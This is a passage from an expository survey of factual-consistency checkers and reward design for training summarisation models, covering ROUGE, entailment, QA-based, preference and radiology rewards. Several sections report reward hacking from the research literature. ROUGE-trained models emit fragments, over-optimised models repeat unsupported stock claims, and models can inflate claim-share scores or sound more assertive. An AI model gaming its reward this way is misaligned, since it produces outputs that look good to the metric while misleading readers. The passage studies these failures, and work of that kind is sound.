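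Later classifiers used more varied material. AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, learned from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven language tasks. MiniCheck relies on errors written by a large language model. Its seven-billion-parameter version trained on about 14,000 NLI examples and 21,000 synthetic ones. A smaller version, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on a standard benchmark at about one four-hundredth of the cost, according to Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*

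Such a classifier returns a probability that the source supports the Harwick sentence, and anything below 0.5 usually counts as unsupported. It gives no reason and doesn't point to the error. These classifiers also often fail on sentences of this kind. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested three versions of MiniCheck and two GPT models on claims that shared varying amounts of wording with their sources. The checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries that copied most of their wording from the source. They also rejected many correct claims that paraphrased the source heavily. Godbole and Jia concluded that word overlap may account for much of the checkers' behaviour.

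Long sources cause a further problem because a classifier with a short input limit has to split the document into chunks. It checks the claim against each chunk and keeps the highest score. If half of the evidence is on page 1 and half on page 9, no single chunk supports the claim. When Godbole and Jia limited the largest MiniCheck model to chunks of 500 tokens, it labelled 6% fewer claims as supported on average. The change mostly affected claims whose wording came from several chunks.

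Small classifiers are also weak on claims that follow only from several facts together. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared MiniCheck with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which was given nine worked examples. MiniCheck scored 59 out of 100 and o1 scored 75 on CoverBench, a collection of complex claims about tables and other structured data. The gap was only three points on scientific claims.

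### Splitting a summary into claims

A summary sentence often contains several facts, and a single verdict doesn't show which of them is wrong. Claim-based checkers therefore first have a language model split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one fact. A second model then checks each claim separately. The Harwick sentence might yield these:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
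| The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge. | Supported |
| Engineers found cracks in the bridge's supports. | Supported |
| All five supports had cracks. | Unsupported |

The output is a list of verdicts, which a program can turn into a score in several ways. One is to take the share of supported claims, which is 2/3 here. Another is to fail the whole text if any claim is unsupported, which gives this sentence a score of 0.

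The share depends on how the model splits the text. If it had merged the second and third claims, the score would have been 1/2. If it had added the claim "The Mill Street bridge has five supports", the score would have been 3/4. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, conclude that scores from different splitting methods are not interchangeable, even if the checking step is the same. When the share is used as a reward, a summariser can also raise it by adding trivial true claims without correcting the false one.

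Claims must also make sense on their own. For example, "They voted to close it" cannot be checked until the pronouns are replaced with what they refer to. Seo and colleagues used a language model to filter a collection of 14 benchmarks for statements that were unclear in isolation, such as "This is not considered overpopulation". The filter removed about 42% of the examples.

The best-known claim-based checkers, including FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, originally looked for evidence in outside sources such as Wikipedia. They can also check summaries, but what they measure depends on the evidence they use. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that outside knowledge raised the scores of human-written summaries. In specialised fields, researchers sometimes replace free-form claims with facts of a fixed kind, such as the diagnoses that the program CheXpert extracts from radiology reports.

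Splitting a single sentence before checking it barely changes the accuracy of the verdict. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten checkers on 12 datasets, with and without GPT-4.1 splitting the text first, and no checker's score changed by more than 0.5 points. Most of the texts were single sentences, so the result is weak evidence about whole summaries.

Claim-based scores seem better at measuring how wrong a text is. Gharsallah and colleagues had a language model corrupt correct answers to questions in four stages. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from 4 July to 5 August 1776, then to 1781, and by the last stage the answer describes the colonies as leaving Spanish rule. Checkers that split answers into claims followed these stages more closely than language models that judged each answer as a whole. The test compared answers with a correct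 answer instead of a source document, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one takes many model calls. A summary with nine claims requires one call to split it and up to nine to check the claims. If a training method samples eight such summaries per source, it needs up to 80 calls for each source.

Some checkers mark the faulty words directly. In the Harwick sentence they might mark "all", "all five" or "all five supports", and none of these is clearly right. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on the unit of annotation and the scoring formula. Human annotators also disagree about the boundaries. In a dataset where several annotators had marked errors in the same texts, Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The score for exact matches was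 only 0.29 out of 1.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can check factual consistency from a prompt alone. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which contains the source, the summary, a definition of groundedness and an instruction to give a score from 1 to 5. Developers can instead ask for a label, a list of errors or an explanation.

A capable model should notice that "all five" conflicts with "two of the bridge's five". But the prompt doesn't specify how far one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence should lower the score, so 2, 3 and 4 are all defensible. Repeated runs of the same prompt can also give different answers. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports results for three judges that each rated the same summaries three times. Llama 3.1's accuracy varied noticeably from run to run, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly stable. The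 best judge overall was not the best on every dataset.

The wording of the prompt also affects what the judge measures. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judge 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Human annotators had labelled the answers for truth. When the prompt asked whether a short reference answer supported everything in the answer being judged, many judges rejected true additions. Most judges agreed better with the human labels when the prompt asked about truth. To measure a summary's factual consistency, however, the prompt needs to ask whether the source text supports everything in the summary.

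Adding nine worked examples to the prompt also improved almost every language model that Seo and colleagues tested. They suspect that short instructions can't cover all the borderline cases.

Many judges now produce written reasoning before they answer, which can raise their scores substantially. In tests by Si and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 with reasoning and 76.8 without. But reasoning made little difference to the accuracy of ClearCheck, an eight-billion-parameter checker that Seo and colleagues trained to answer either directly or after written reasoning.

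Si and colleagues' checker, FaithLens, is a small model that reasons, explains its verdict and then gives a label. They trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO. One part of the reward was for a correct label and another for a useful explanation, measured by whether an untrained Llama model chose the right label after being given the explanation. Without the reinforcement learning stage, FaithLens's score fell from 86.4 to 82.6, so reinforcement learning can improve checkers as well as summaries.

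### How researchers test checkers

Researchers test a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. The most widely used collection, LLM-AggreFact, combines 11 datasets that pair claims with source documents. Two contain summaries of news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail and XSum datasets. Others cover meetings, interviews and answers based on retrieved documents.

Plain accuracy is misleading on such data because the two labels are rarely equally common. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues combined, the share of consistent summaries ranged from 7% to 91%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of consistent summaries that the checker accepts and the share of inconsistent summaries that it rejects.

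Take 100 summary sentences, of which 90 are consistent and 10 are not, and three invented checkers:

| | Accepts consistent | Rejects inconsistent | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
| Lenient checker | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87% | 75% |
| Strict checker | 54 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 63% | 75% |

The checker that accepts everything has the highest plain accuracy of the three, but its balanced accuracy is no better than guessing. Balanced accuracy does not distinguish the lenient checker from the strict one, even though the lenient one rejects 15 sentences and the strict one 45, when only 10 are wrong.

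Godbole and Jia found the same pattern in real checkers. On a dataset of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. The largest MiniCheck model had nearly the reverse rates and the same balanced accuracy. The two checkers also often rejected different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

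The human labels also contain errors. For QAGS, Wang and colleagues had three people judge each summary sentence. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.51 for CNN and Daily Mail and 0.34 for XSum. *TRUE* describes a manual review of 80 texts on which the three best checkers all disagreed with the human label. The label seemed wrong for 35 of these texts, whereas only 10 of 100 randomly chosen texts had wrong labels.

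Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and judged 117 to be mislabelled and 159 to be ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After they corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place in their ranking, behind o1 and two other reasoning models.

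This correction may favour large language models. To save work, Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where at least one of four language models had disagreed with the human label and three automatic judges had approved that model's reasoning, so they would have missed any wrong label that all four models agreed with. They left those four models out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to make similar mistakes.

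### Current results

Si and colleagues published the newest broad comparison of checkers in December 2025. It uses corrected versions of the LLM-AggreFact datasets and a twelfth dataset, HoVer, whose claims require several steps of reasoning. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of the checker's verdicts with that label that are right and the share of cases with that label that it finds. The table shows a selection of the results.

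| Checker | All 12 datasets | CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Cost of about 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 86.8 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 74.1 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 80.7 | 70.0 | not listed |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | not listed |

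FaithLens's lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, especially since its own developers ran the comparison. The difference in cost matters more for training. Suppose training uses 10,000 articles and samples eight one-sentence summaries of each. At these prices, the 80,000 checks would cost about $1,000 with GPT-5.2 and $7 with FaithLens.

The second column shows how unevenly checkers perform. AlignScore, which many training studies use to measure improvement, does far worse on CNN and Daily Mail summaries than on the other datasets. One likely reason is that each of these summaries has about three sentences but only one label, so a single small error determines the label. On XSum, where the summaries are single sentences, AlignScore reached 68.0 and FaithLens 79.0.

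Newer language models have been tested as judges on narrower tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with human labels of factual consistency on about 91% of the items, at 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question. The paper describes the task as largely saturated for leading models. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) reports strong agreement between DeepSeek-V3.2 and human annotators on 120 summaries of conversations. These results suggest that the best judges now come close to human annotators on ordinary cases. However, even FaithJudge made many mistakes on the hard cases in FaithBench.

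The best checker in 2021 was SummaC, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six news datasets. QuestEval reached 69.4% and FactCC 62.8%. These figures cannot be compared with those in the table because both the datasets and the formula have changed.

### Ranking systems and judging single summaries

Many early studies tested checkers only on whether they ranked summarisation systems in the same order as people did. A checker can pass that test and still misjudge a large share of individual summaries.

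The lenient checker described above rejects 60% of faulty sentences and 10% of correct ones. If one system makes errors in 5% of its sentences and another in 15%, the checker will reject about 12.5% of the first system's sentences and 17.5% of the second's. Over several thousand sentences, chance hardly affects these averages, so the checker almost certainly ranks the better system first. But about three-quarters of the sentences it rejects from the better system are correct (9.5 of the 12.5 percentage points).

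Real checkers show a milder version of this contrast. Godbole and Jia found that none of their five checkers reversed a statistically significant difference between two systems, although the checkers often missed such a difference or reported one that wasn't there. The checkers were much worse at estimating how often a system made errors. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 13 percentage points and the share of faulty summaries by up to 30 points. Two of the MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates on the same summaries.

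A training reward depends on individual verdicts. Suppose GRPO samples eight summaries of one article, each a single correct sentence, and the lenient checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of the eight is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%. If it rejects exactly one, that summary receives an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven receive +0.38 each, so the update pushes the model strongly away from a correct summary.

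Random mistakes like these slow training but largely cancel out over thousands of updates, just as they do in a ranking of systems. However, if a checker regularly rejects correct paraphrases and accepts errors in copied wording, as Godbole and Jia observed, these systematic mistakes push every update in the same direction, and the model learns to copy.

A checker used to provide rewards for GRPO or DPO must also compare summaries of the same source, which may differ in a single word, whereas most benchmarks mix claims about many sources. Gharsallah and colleagues describe BUMP, a dataset that tests same-source comparison with 889 pairs, each containing a reference summary and a copy into which a person has inserted one error. The checkers that best separated correct from faulty summaries across the whole dataset were not always the ones that most reliably scored a summary above its own corrupted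 copy.

A checker that scores almost every summary between 0.95 and 0.99 may rank them well but give them nearly the same reward. Ye and colleagues point out that the distribution of a checker's scores affects training, and that researchers have hardly studied it. Different checkers also use different scales, so a developer who adds their scores together has to choose weights by hand.

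## The first rewards: comparison with a reference, and human preference

Researchers began training summarisers by reinforcement learning before most of these checkers existed, and their first rewards compared the model's summary with a human-written one. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used the simplest such comparison, word overlap, measured by ROUGE-L.

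### Rewarding word overlap

Their summariser was a recurrent network that could copy words from the article. It learned first by maximum likelihood from 287,113 CNN and Daily Mail articles and then by policy gradient, with the ROUGE-L score of its own greedy summary as the baseline. Paulus and colleagues suspected that a model could raise its ROUGE score without writing better summaries, so they also trained a version on a weighted sum of two losses:

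$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$ is the reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the reward rises, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ML}}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss. Although $\gamma$ was set to 0.9984, the likelihood loss still mattered, because $\gamma$ also has to make up for the difference in size between the two losses.

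Five people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, scored each summary of 100 test articles from 1 to 10 on readability and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts).

| Final training stage | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
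| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores produced the worst summaries, which often ended in fragments. One about the Bahrain Grand Prix ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44 for the mixed model's summary of the same article.

A model can raise its expected ROUGE-1 score by adding fragments. Suppose a summary has a score of $F = 2m/N$, where $m$ is the number of words it shares with the reference and $N$ is the number of words in the two texts together. Adding a word that has a probability $p$ of matching a word in the reference changes the expected score to $2(m+p)/(N+1)$, which is higher than $F$ whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. At a score of 0.4, any word with more than a 20% chance of a match is worth adding, whether or not it belongs to a sentence. ROUGE-L works the same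 way for words that extend the longest common subsequence. At that score, the model also gains on average by including a figure that has only a 25% chance of matching the reference.

Mixing in the likelihood loss made the summaries read better, but they still contained factual errors. In its summary of the Grand Prix article, the mixed model wrote that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". According to the article, the team-mates were Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg, and the 11 races were those since a collision in Belgium the year before. Paulus and colleagues did not ask their raters about accuracy, so the good relevance scores are not evidence that the summaries were accurate.

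### Entailment and questions

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, tried to reward accuracy more directly. For each of the $n$ sentences $s_i$ in the generated summary, an entailment model estimates the probability that the reference $y^*$ entails it. The reward is the average of these probabilities, multiplied by the length of the summary relative to the reference:

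$$r_{\text{entail}}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|y^*|} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(y^* \vDash s_i)$$

Without the length factor, very short sentences would score misleadingly high. "The council voted", for example, follows from almost any reference about a council's decision.

Pasunuru and Bansal used the reference as the premise, reasoning that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails the summary, then the article entails the summary. They also tried using the article as the premise, but this worked less well, most likely because their entailment model had not been trained on such long premises. SummaC later addressed this problem by comparing single sentences.

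Pasunuru and Bansal paired the entailment reward with a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words. To identify those words, they trained a small network on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, to predict which words people had marked as answers. To avoid choosing weights for the two rewards, they alternated between them from one small batch of articles to the next. As in the earlier study, they used the greedy summary as the baseline and mixed in the likelihood loss.

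On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the two rewards together raised ROUGE-L from 36.07 to 37.10. The entailment score rose less than one might expect, even though it was used as a reward. It averaged 27.2% for the model trained only by likelihood, 28.2% for one trained with plain ROUGE as the reward, and 29.0% for one trained with the entailment reward. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible with plain ROUGE alone.

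In a human comparison on 100 articles, raters found the two-reward model's summary more relevant in 55 cases and an earlier system's in 34. Better accuracy is only one possible reason, because the relevance question also covered importance and repetition, and the two systems differed in more than the new rewards.

Question answering is another way to compare a summary with a reference. In *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues (2021) generated questions from both texts and rewarded the summariser when the answers agreed. Questions from the reference can reveal information that the summary omits, while those from the summary can reveal information that it adds.

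Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, checked summaries against the article instead, as QAGS does. To avoid the slowness of QAGS, they designed a score, QUALS, that has no separate answering step. A single language model reads the summary and writes questions together with their answers. The same model then calculates how probable each of these pairs is given the article $x$ and given the summary $y$:

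$$\text{QUALS}(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{L_m}\Big(\log p(q_m \mid x) - \log p(q_m \mid y)\Big)$$

where $q_m$ is one of the $M$ question-answer pairs and $L_m$ is its length in tokens. Take the summary that puts cracks in all five supports of the Harwick bridge. The pair "Where were the cracks? In all five supports" is probable given the summary and much less so given the article. If the average log-probability per token is −0.4 with the summary and −1.9 with the article, the pair contributes −1.5 to the sum. A pair that fits both texts equally well contributes 0. QUALS is about 55 times as fast as QAGS.

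Nan and colleagues first used QUALS as the reward in an ordinary policy gradient, but the summaries became unintelligible. They then switched to contrastive learning, which trains the model to make summaries with high QUALS scores more probable and those with low scores less probable. DPO, published two years later, also learns from good and bad examples this way.

On XSum, contrastive learning raised the average QAGS score from 29.8 to 34.4, while the FactCC score fell. Both scores are weak evidence of factual consistency, because the two metrics match human judgments poorly on XSum, and QAGS is similar enough to QUALS to miss the same errors.

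### A reward learned from human comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons, each between two summaries of the same Reddit post, and trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer.

The raters judged how well each summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. Their instructions listed six qualities, roughly in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they understood from the summaries alone, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then recorded on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how sure they were. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the worst performers. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time,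 while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The reward model $r$ is a copy of the likelihood-trained summariser with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary that the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta\, d(y)$ in place of the reward. If the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The formula uses only the choice and not the reason for it, so a rater's dislike of an invented fact counts exactly as much as a dislike of clumsy style.

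The reward model nevertheless learned something about factual consistency. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored the original higher 97% of the time. It also learned a bias towards longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

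Stiennon and colleagues then trained summarisers with PPO to raise this reward. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a likelihood-trained model ten times its size. Separate ratings of accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes) also improved, coverage most of all.

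Accuracy and coverage can conflict. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that she will cry while trying on dresses and offend her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party will get little done. One summary covered both worries but wrongly said she was unsure about trying on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the mother-in-law. Four of seven raters chose the inaccurate summary. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how often raters choose coverage over accuracy.

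Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training several summarisers on an earlier version of it, with KL penalties of different strengths. People liked the summaries better after a little optimisation, but with more, the predicted preference kept rising while the real one fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored higher were the ones that people liked less. The final summarisers had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting models, while the most extreme test model reached about 250.

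For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, an over-optimised model wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by more in the same style and a plea for help. The researchers noted that these summaries still reflected the rough gist of the posts. But "tried reasonable compromise" appears in the summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a broken fridge and a job search. The model probably repeated this claim across such different posts because the reward model scored it highly, not because the posts supported it.

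In another test, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest score. When they used ROUGE as the score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

### How much factual errors weigh in human preference

Even without over-optimisation, a reward based on preference can only be as sensitive to factual errors as the raters are. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured this sensitivity on 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowd workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, while another group marked ten types of error. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score by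 far the most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the request (which, for a summary, includes the article) lowered it much less.

One reason may be that people overlook such errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either cautiously or assertively, without telling the crowd workers. They checked about 300 of the texts themselves and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The table gives the percentage of texts with each error, excluding refusals.

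| Instruction to the model | Inconsistent: crowd workers | Inconsistent: researchers | Factually wrong: crowd workers | Factually wrong: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Write cautiously | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Write assertively | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' percentages is based on only about 50 to 60 texts, so the differences among those percentages are uncertain. The gap between the researchers and the crowd workers is much larger, especially for assertive texts. Assertive texts also received higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so a model trained on such ratings could learn to write more assertively without becoming more accurate.

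These results probably apply less to the Reddit summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters and kept checking their work, and Hosking and colleagues suggest using a pool of trained annotators as a partial remedy. A summary is also quicker to check against a short Reddit post than against a news article.

### Facts that only the reference contains

Human raters can compare a summary with its source, and QUALS does so automatically. The other rewards described here, like the radiology reward of Zhang and colleagues, treat the reference as the truth, so they can penalise a summary for omitting a fact that is in the reference but not in the source.

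The table shows the rewards for four possible summaries in the Harwick example, assuming that the entailment model makes no mistakes. The second summary is a word-for-word copy of the reference, which adds a cost of £2 million.

| Summary | Supported by the article? | ROUGE-L | Entailment by the reference, with length factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge will close for repairs. | Yes | 0.80 | 0.67 |
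| The bridge will close for repairs costing £2 million. | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The bridge will close for repairs costing £3 million. | No | 0.89 | 0 |
| The bridge should reopen in October. | Yes | 0.27 | 0 |

ROUGE-L scores a summary with the wrong sum higher than one with no sum, so the model should always guess. With the entailment reward, guessing raises the expected reward only if the guess is right more than two-thirds of the time.

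How much this matters depends on the dataset. Most XSum references contain facts that are not in the article. The CNN and Daily Mail references are closer to their articles, but some also add facts. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference. Ten of these references contained information that was not in the article, and 13 left out a key point. The CNN and Daily Mail references are highlights from the news sites, often written for people who have already seen the headline. When a reference adds facts, Pasunuru and Bansal's transitivity argument fails at its first step, because the article does not entail the reference.

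## Radiology impressions: rewarding the right diagnoses

The two main parts of a radiology report are the findings, which describe the images in detail, and the impression, which sums up what matters for the patient's treatment. An impression makes a better reference than the opening sentence of a news article, because the radiologist writes it as a summary of the findings. It also draws on a fairly small set of possible facts, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose chest X-ray reports to test whether a reward for correct facts reduces errors. Some of them had worked on an earlier summariser for such reports, and about 30% of its impressions contained factual errors or inconsistencies.

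### Turning an impression into a list of diagnoses

In the example where a false summary scored 0.77 on ROUGE-L, the findings describe a pneumothorax and pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) on both sides. The summary reports the effusions but denies the pneumothorax. To catch such reversals, Zhang and colleagues used the CheXpert labeler, a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies rules to decide which of 14 labels fit the text. Most labels are conditions, and one is "no finding". On a large set of reports, the labeler reached an F1 score of over 95% against radiologists' labels.

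Zhang and colleagues left out two labels that they considered ambiguous and all labels that applied to fewer than 3% of reports. That left nine labels for reports from Stanford University Hospital and eight for reports from Rhode Island Hospital. The labeler turns each impression into a fact vector, a list with a 1 for every label that applies and a 0 for every label that doesn't. The factual accuracy score is the share of labels on which the two impressions agree:

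$$s(\hat{v}, v) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[\hat{v}_i = v_i]$$

Here $v$ is the vector for the radiologist's impression, $\hat{v}$ the vector for the generated one and $m$ the number of labels. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two entries are equal and 0 if they differ. With the nine Stanford labels, the example comes out as follows:

| Impression | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion | Other seven labels | Factual accuracy | ROUGE-L |
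|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: "pneumothorax is seen. bilateral pleural effusions continue." | 1 | 1 | all 0 | | |
| False: "no pneumothorax is observed. bilateral pleural effusions continue" | 0 | 1 | all 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Correct: "pneumothorax is observed on radiograph. bilateral pleural effusions continue to be seen." | 1 | 1 | all 0 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0.44 |

The score ranks the two summaries correctly, but reversing a diagnosis lowers it by only one-ninth. Omitting the pneumothorax would lower it by the same amount, because the label is 0 either way.

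Vague summaries can also score fairly well. "No significant interval change" names no condition, so the labeler treats it as "no finding". If the radiologist reported only a pleural effusion, this phrase would be wrong on two labels but still score 7/9, or 0.78. In a published example where the radiologist's impression mentions five of the conditions, the phrase scored 0.33.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

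$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{R}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{C}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R}}$ is a reinforcement learning loss with ROUGE-L as the reward, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{C}}$ is one with factual accuracy as the reward, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss, which keeps the language fluent. Zhang and colleagues chose weights of 0.97, 0.97 and 0.03 by testing values on validation data. Both reinforcement learning losses use the greedy summary's score as the baseline, a method called self-critical training.

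Suppose the model's greedy summary is the false one in the table and its sampled summary is the correct one. The sampled summary scores 0.11 higher on factual accuracy but 0.33 lower on ROUGE-L. The weighted difference in reward is $0.97 \times (0.11 - 0.33) = -0.21$, so the update makes the correct summary less probable. When the two rewards have equal weights, a change of wording can easily outweigh a wrong diagnosis. Both rewards move in the same direction when the summaries have similar wording. For example, deleting "no" from the false summary corrects it and raises both scores.

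### Results at two hospitals

Zhang and colleagues collected 130,850 reports from Stanford and 139,654 from Rhode Island. They split them by date, so the models were tested on reports written after the ones they had learned from. At Stanford, the training reports end in April 2014 and the test reports run from September to December. The summariser was a recurrent network that could copy words from the findings. After maximum-likelihood training, the researchers trained it further with three versions of reinforcement learning, all of which kept the likelihood loss.

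They measured the results with a factual F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for each label, because a model that never reports a rare condition can still score well on plain accuracy.

| Training | Stanford: ROUGE-L | Stanford: factual F1 | Rhode Island: ROUGE-L | Rhode Island: factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
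| Factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

The factual reward raised factual F1 by 10 points at Stanford and 6 at Rhode Island. With both rewards, the Stanford model improved most on pneumothorax, from 69.5 to 82.9, and hardly at all on pneumonia. When the researchers repeated training from different starting points, the overall gain stayed about the same, but gains for individual conditions varied considerably.

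Rewarding ROUGE alone achieved about three-quarters of the Stanford gain and two-thirds of the Rhode Island gain, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. A likely reason is that maximum likelihood training had led the model to overuse stock phrases. "No significant interval change" made up 34% of its outputs on Stanford's validation reports, compared with 17% of the radiologists' impressions. The phrase shares no words with an impression such as "moderate pulmonary edema with small bilateral effusions", so it scores poorly on ROUGE. Impressions are also short, and many of their words name conditions, so a model has to name the right conditions more often to match more words. Training with both rewards reduced the phrase to 24% of outputs.

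The ROUGE reward alone had already raised factual F1 considerably, so adding the factual reward to it gained only 1.3 more points at Stanford and 1.5 at Rhode Island. Even these gains may overstate the improvement, because the same labeler supplied the reward and measured the result. A model could raise its score partly by using wordings that the labeler detects easily.

### What two radiologists thought

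Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 Stanford reports. They read each report's findings, then ranked the original impression, one by the likelihood-trained model and one by the model trained with both rewards, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often, in percent, they ranked the two-reward model's impression above or below the others.

| | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
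| **Compared with the likelihood-trained model** | | | |
| Fluency | 7 | 60 | 33 |
| Correctness and completeness | 31 | 55 | 14 |
| Overall quality | 48 | 24 | 28 |
| **Compared with the radiologist's impression** | | | |
| Fluency | 17 | 54 | 29 |
| Correctness and completeness | 23 | 49 | 28 |
| Overall quality | 44 | 17 | 39 |

Experts thus judged the summaries more accurate or more complete after reinforcement learning, but less fluent. One published output ends with "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration". Repeating a condition doesn't change the fact vector, so the factual reward doesn't discourage this. The summaries' lead over the original impressions in overall quality, 44 to 39, could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

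The radiologists rated correctness and completeness as a single criterion, so the summaries may have improved mainly because they left out less, which would fit the decline of the stock phrase. The radiologists also did not rate the model trained with ROUGE alone, so there is no human evidence that the factual reward worked better than rewarding word overlap alone.

### Errors that don't change the score

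The fact vector records only whether a condition is present. "Small left pleural effusion" and "large right pleural effusion" have the same vector, although confusing them might lead a doctor to drain the wrong side. Zhang and colleagues also counted uncertain diagnoses as positive, so "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" are equivalent. The labels they dropped include fractures and lung lesions. If a report mentions both a lesion and an effusion, a summary can leave out the lesion without losing factual reward.

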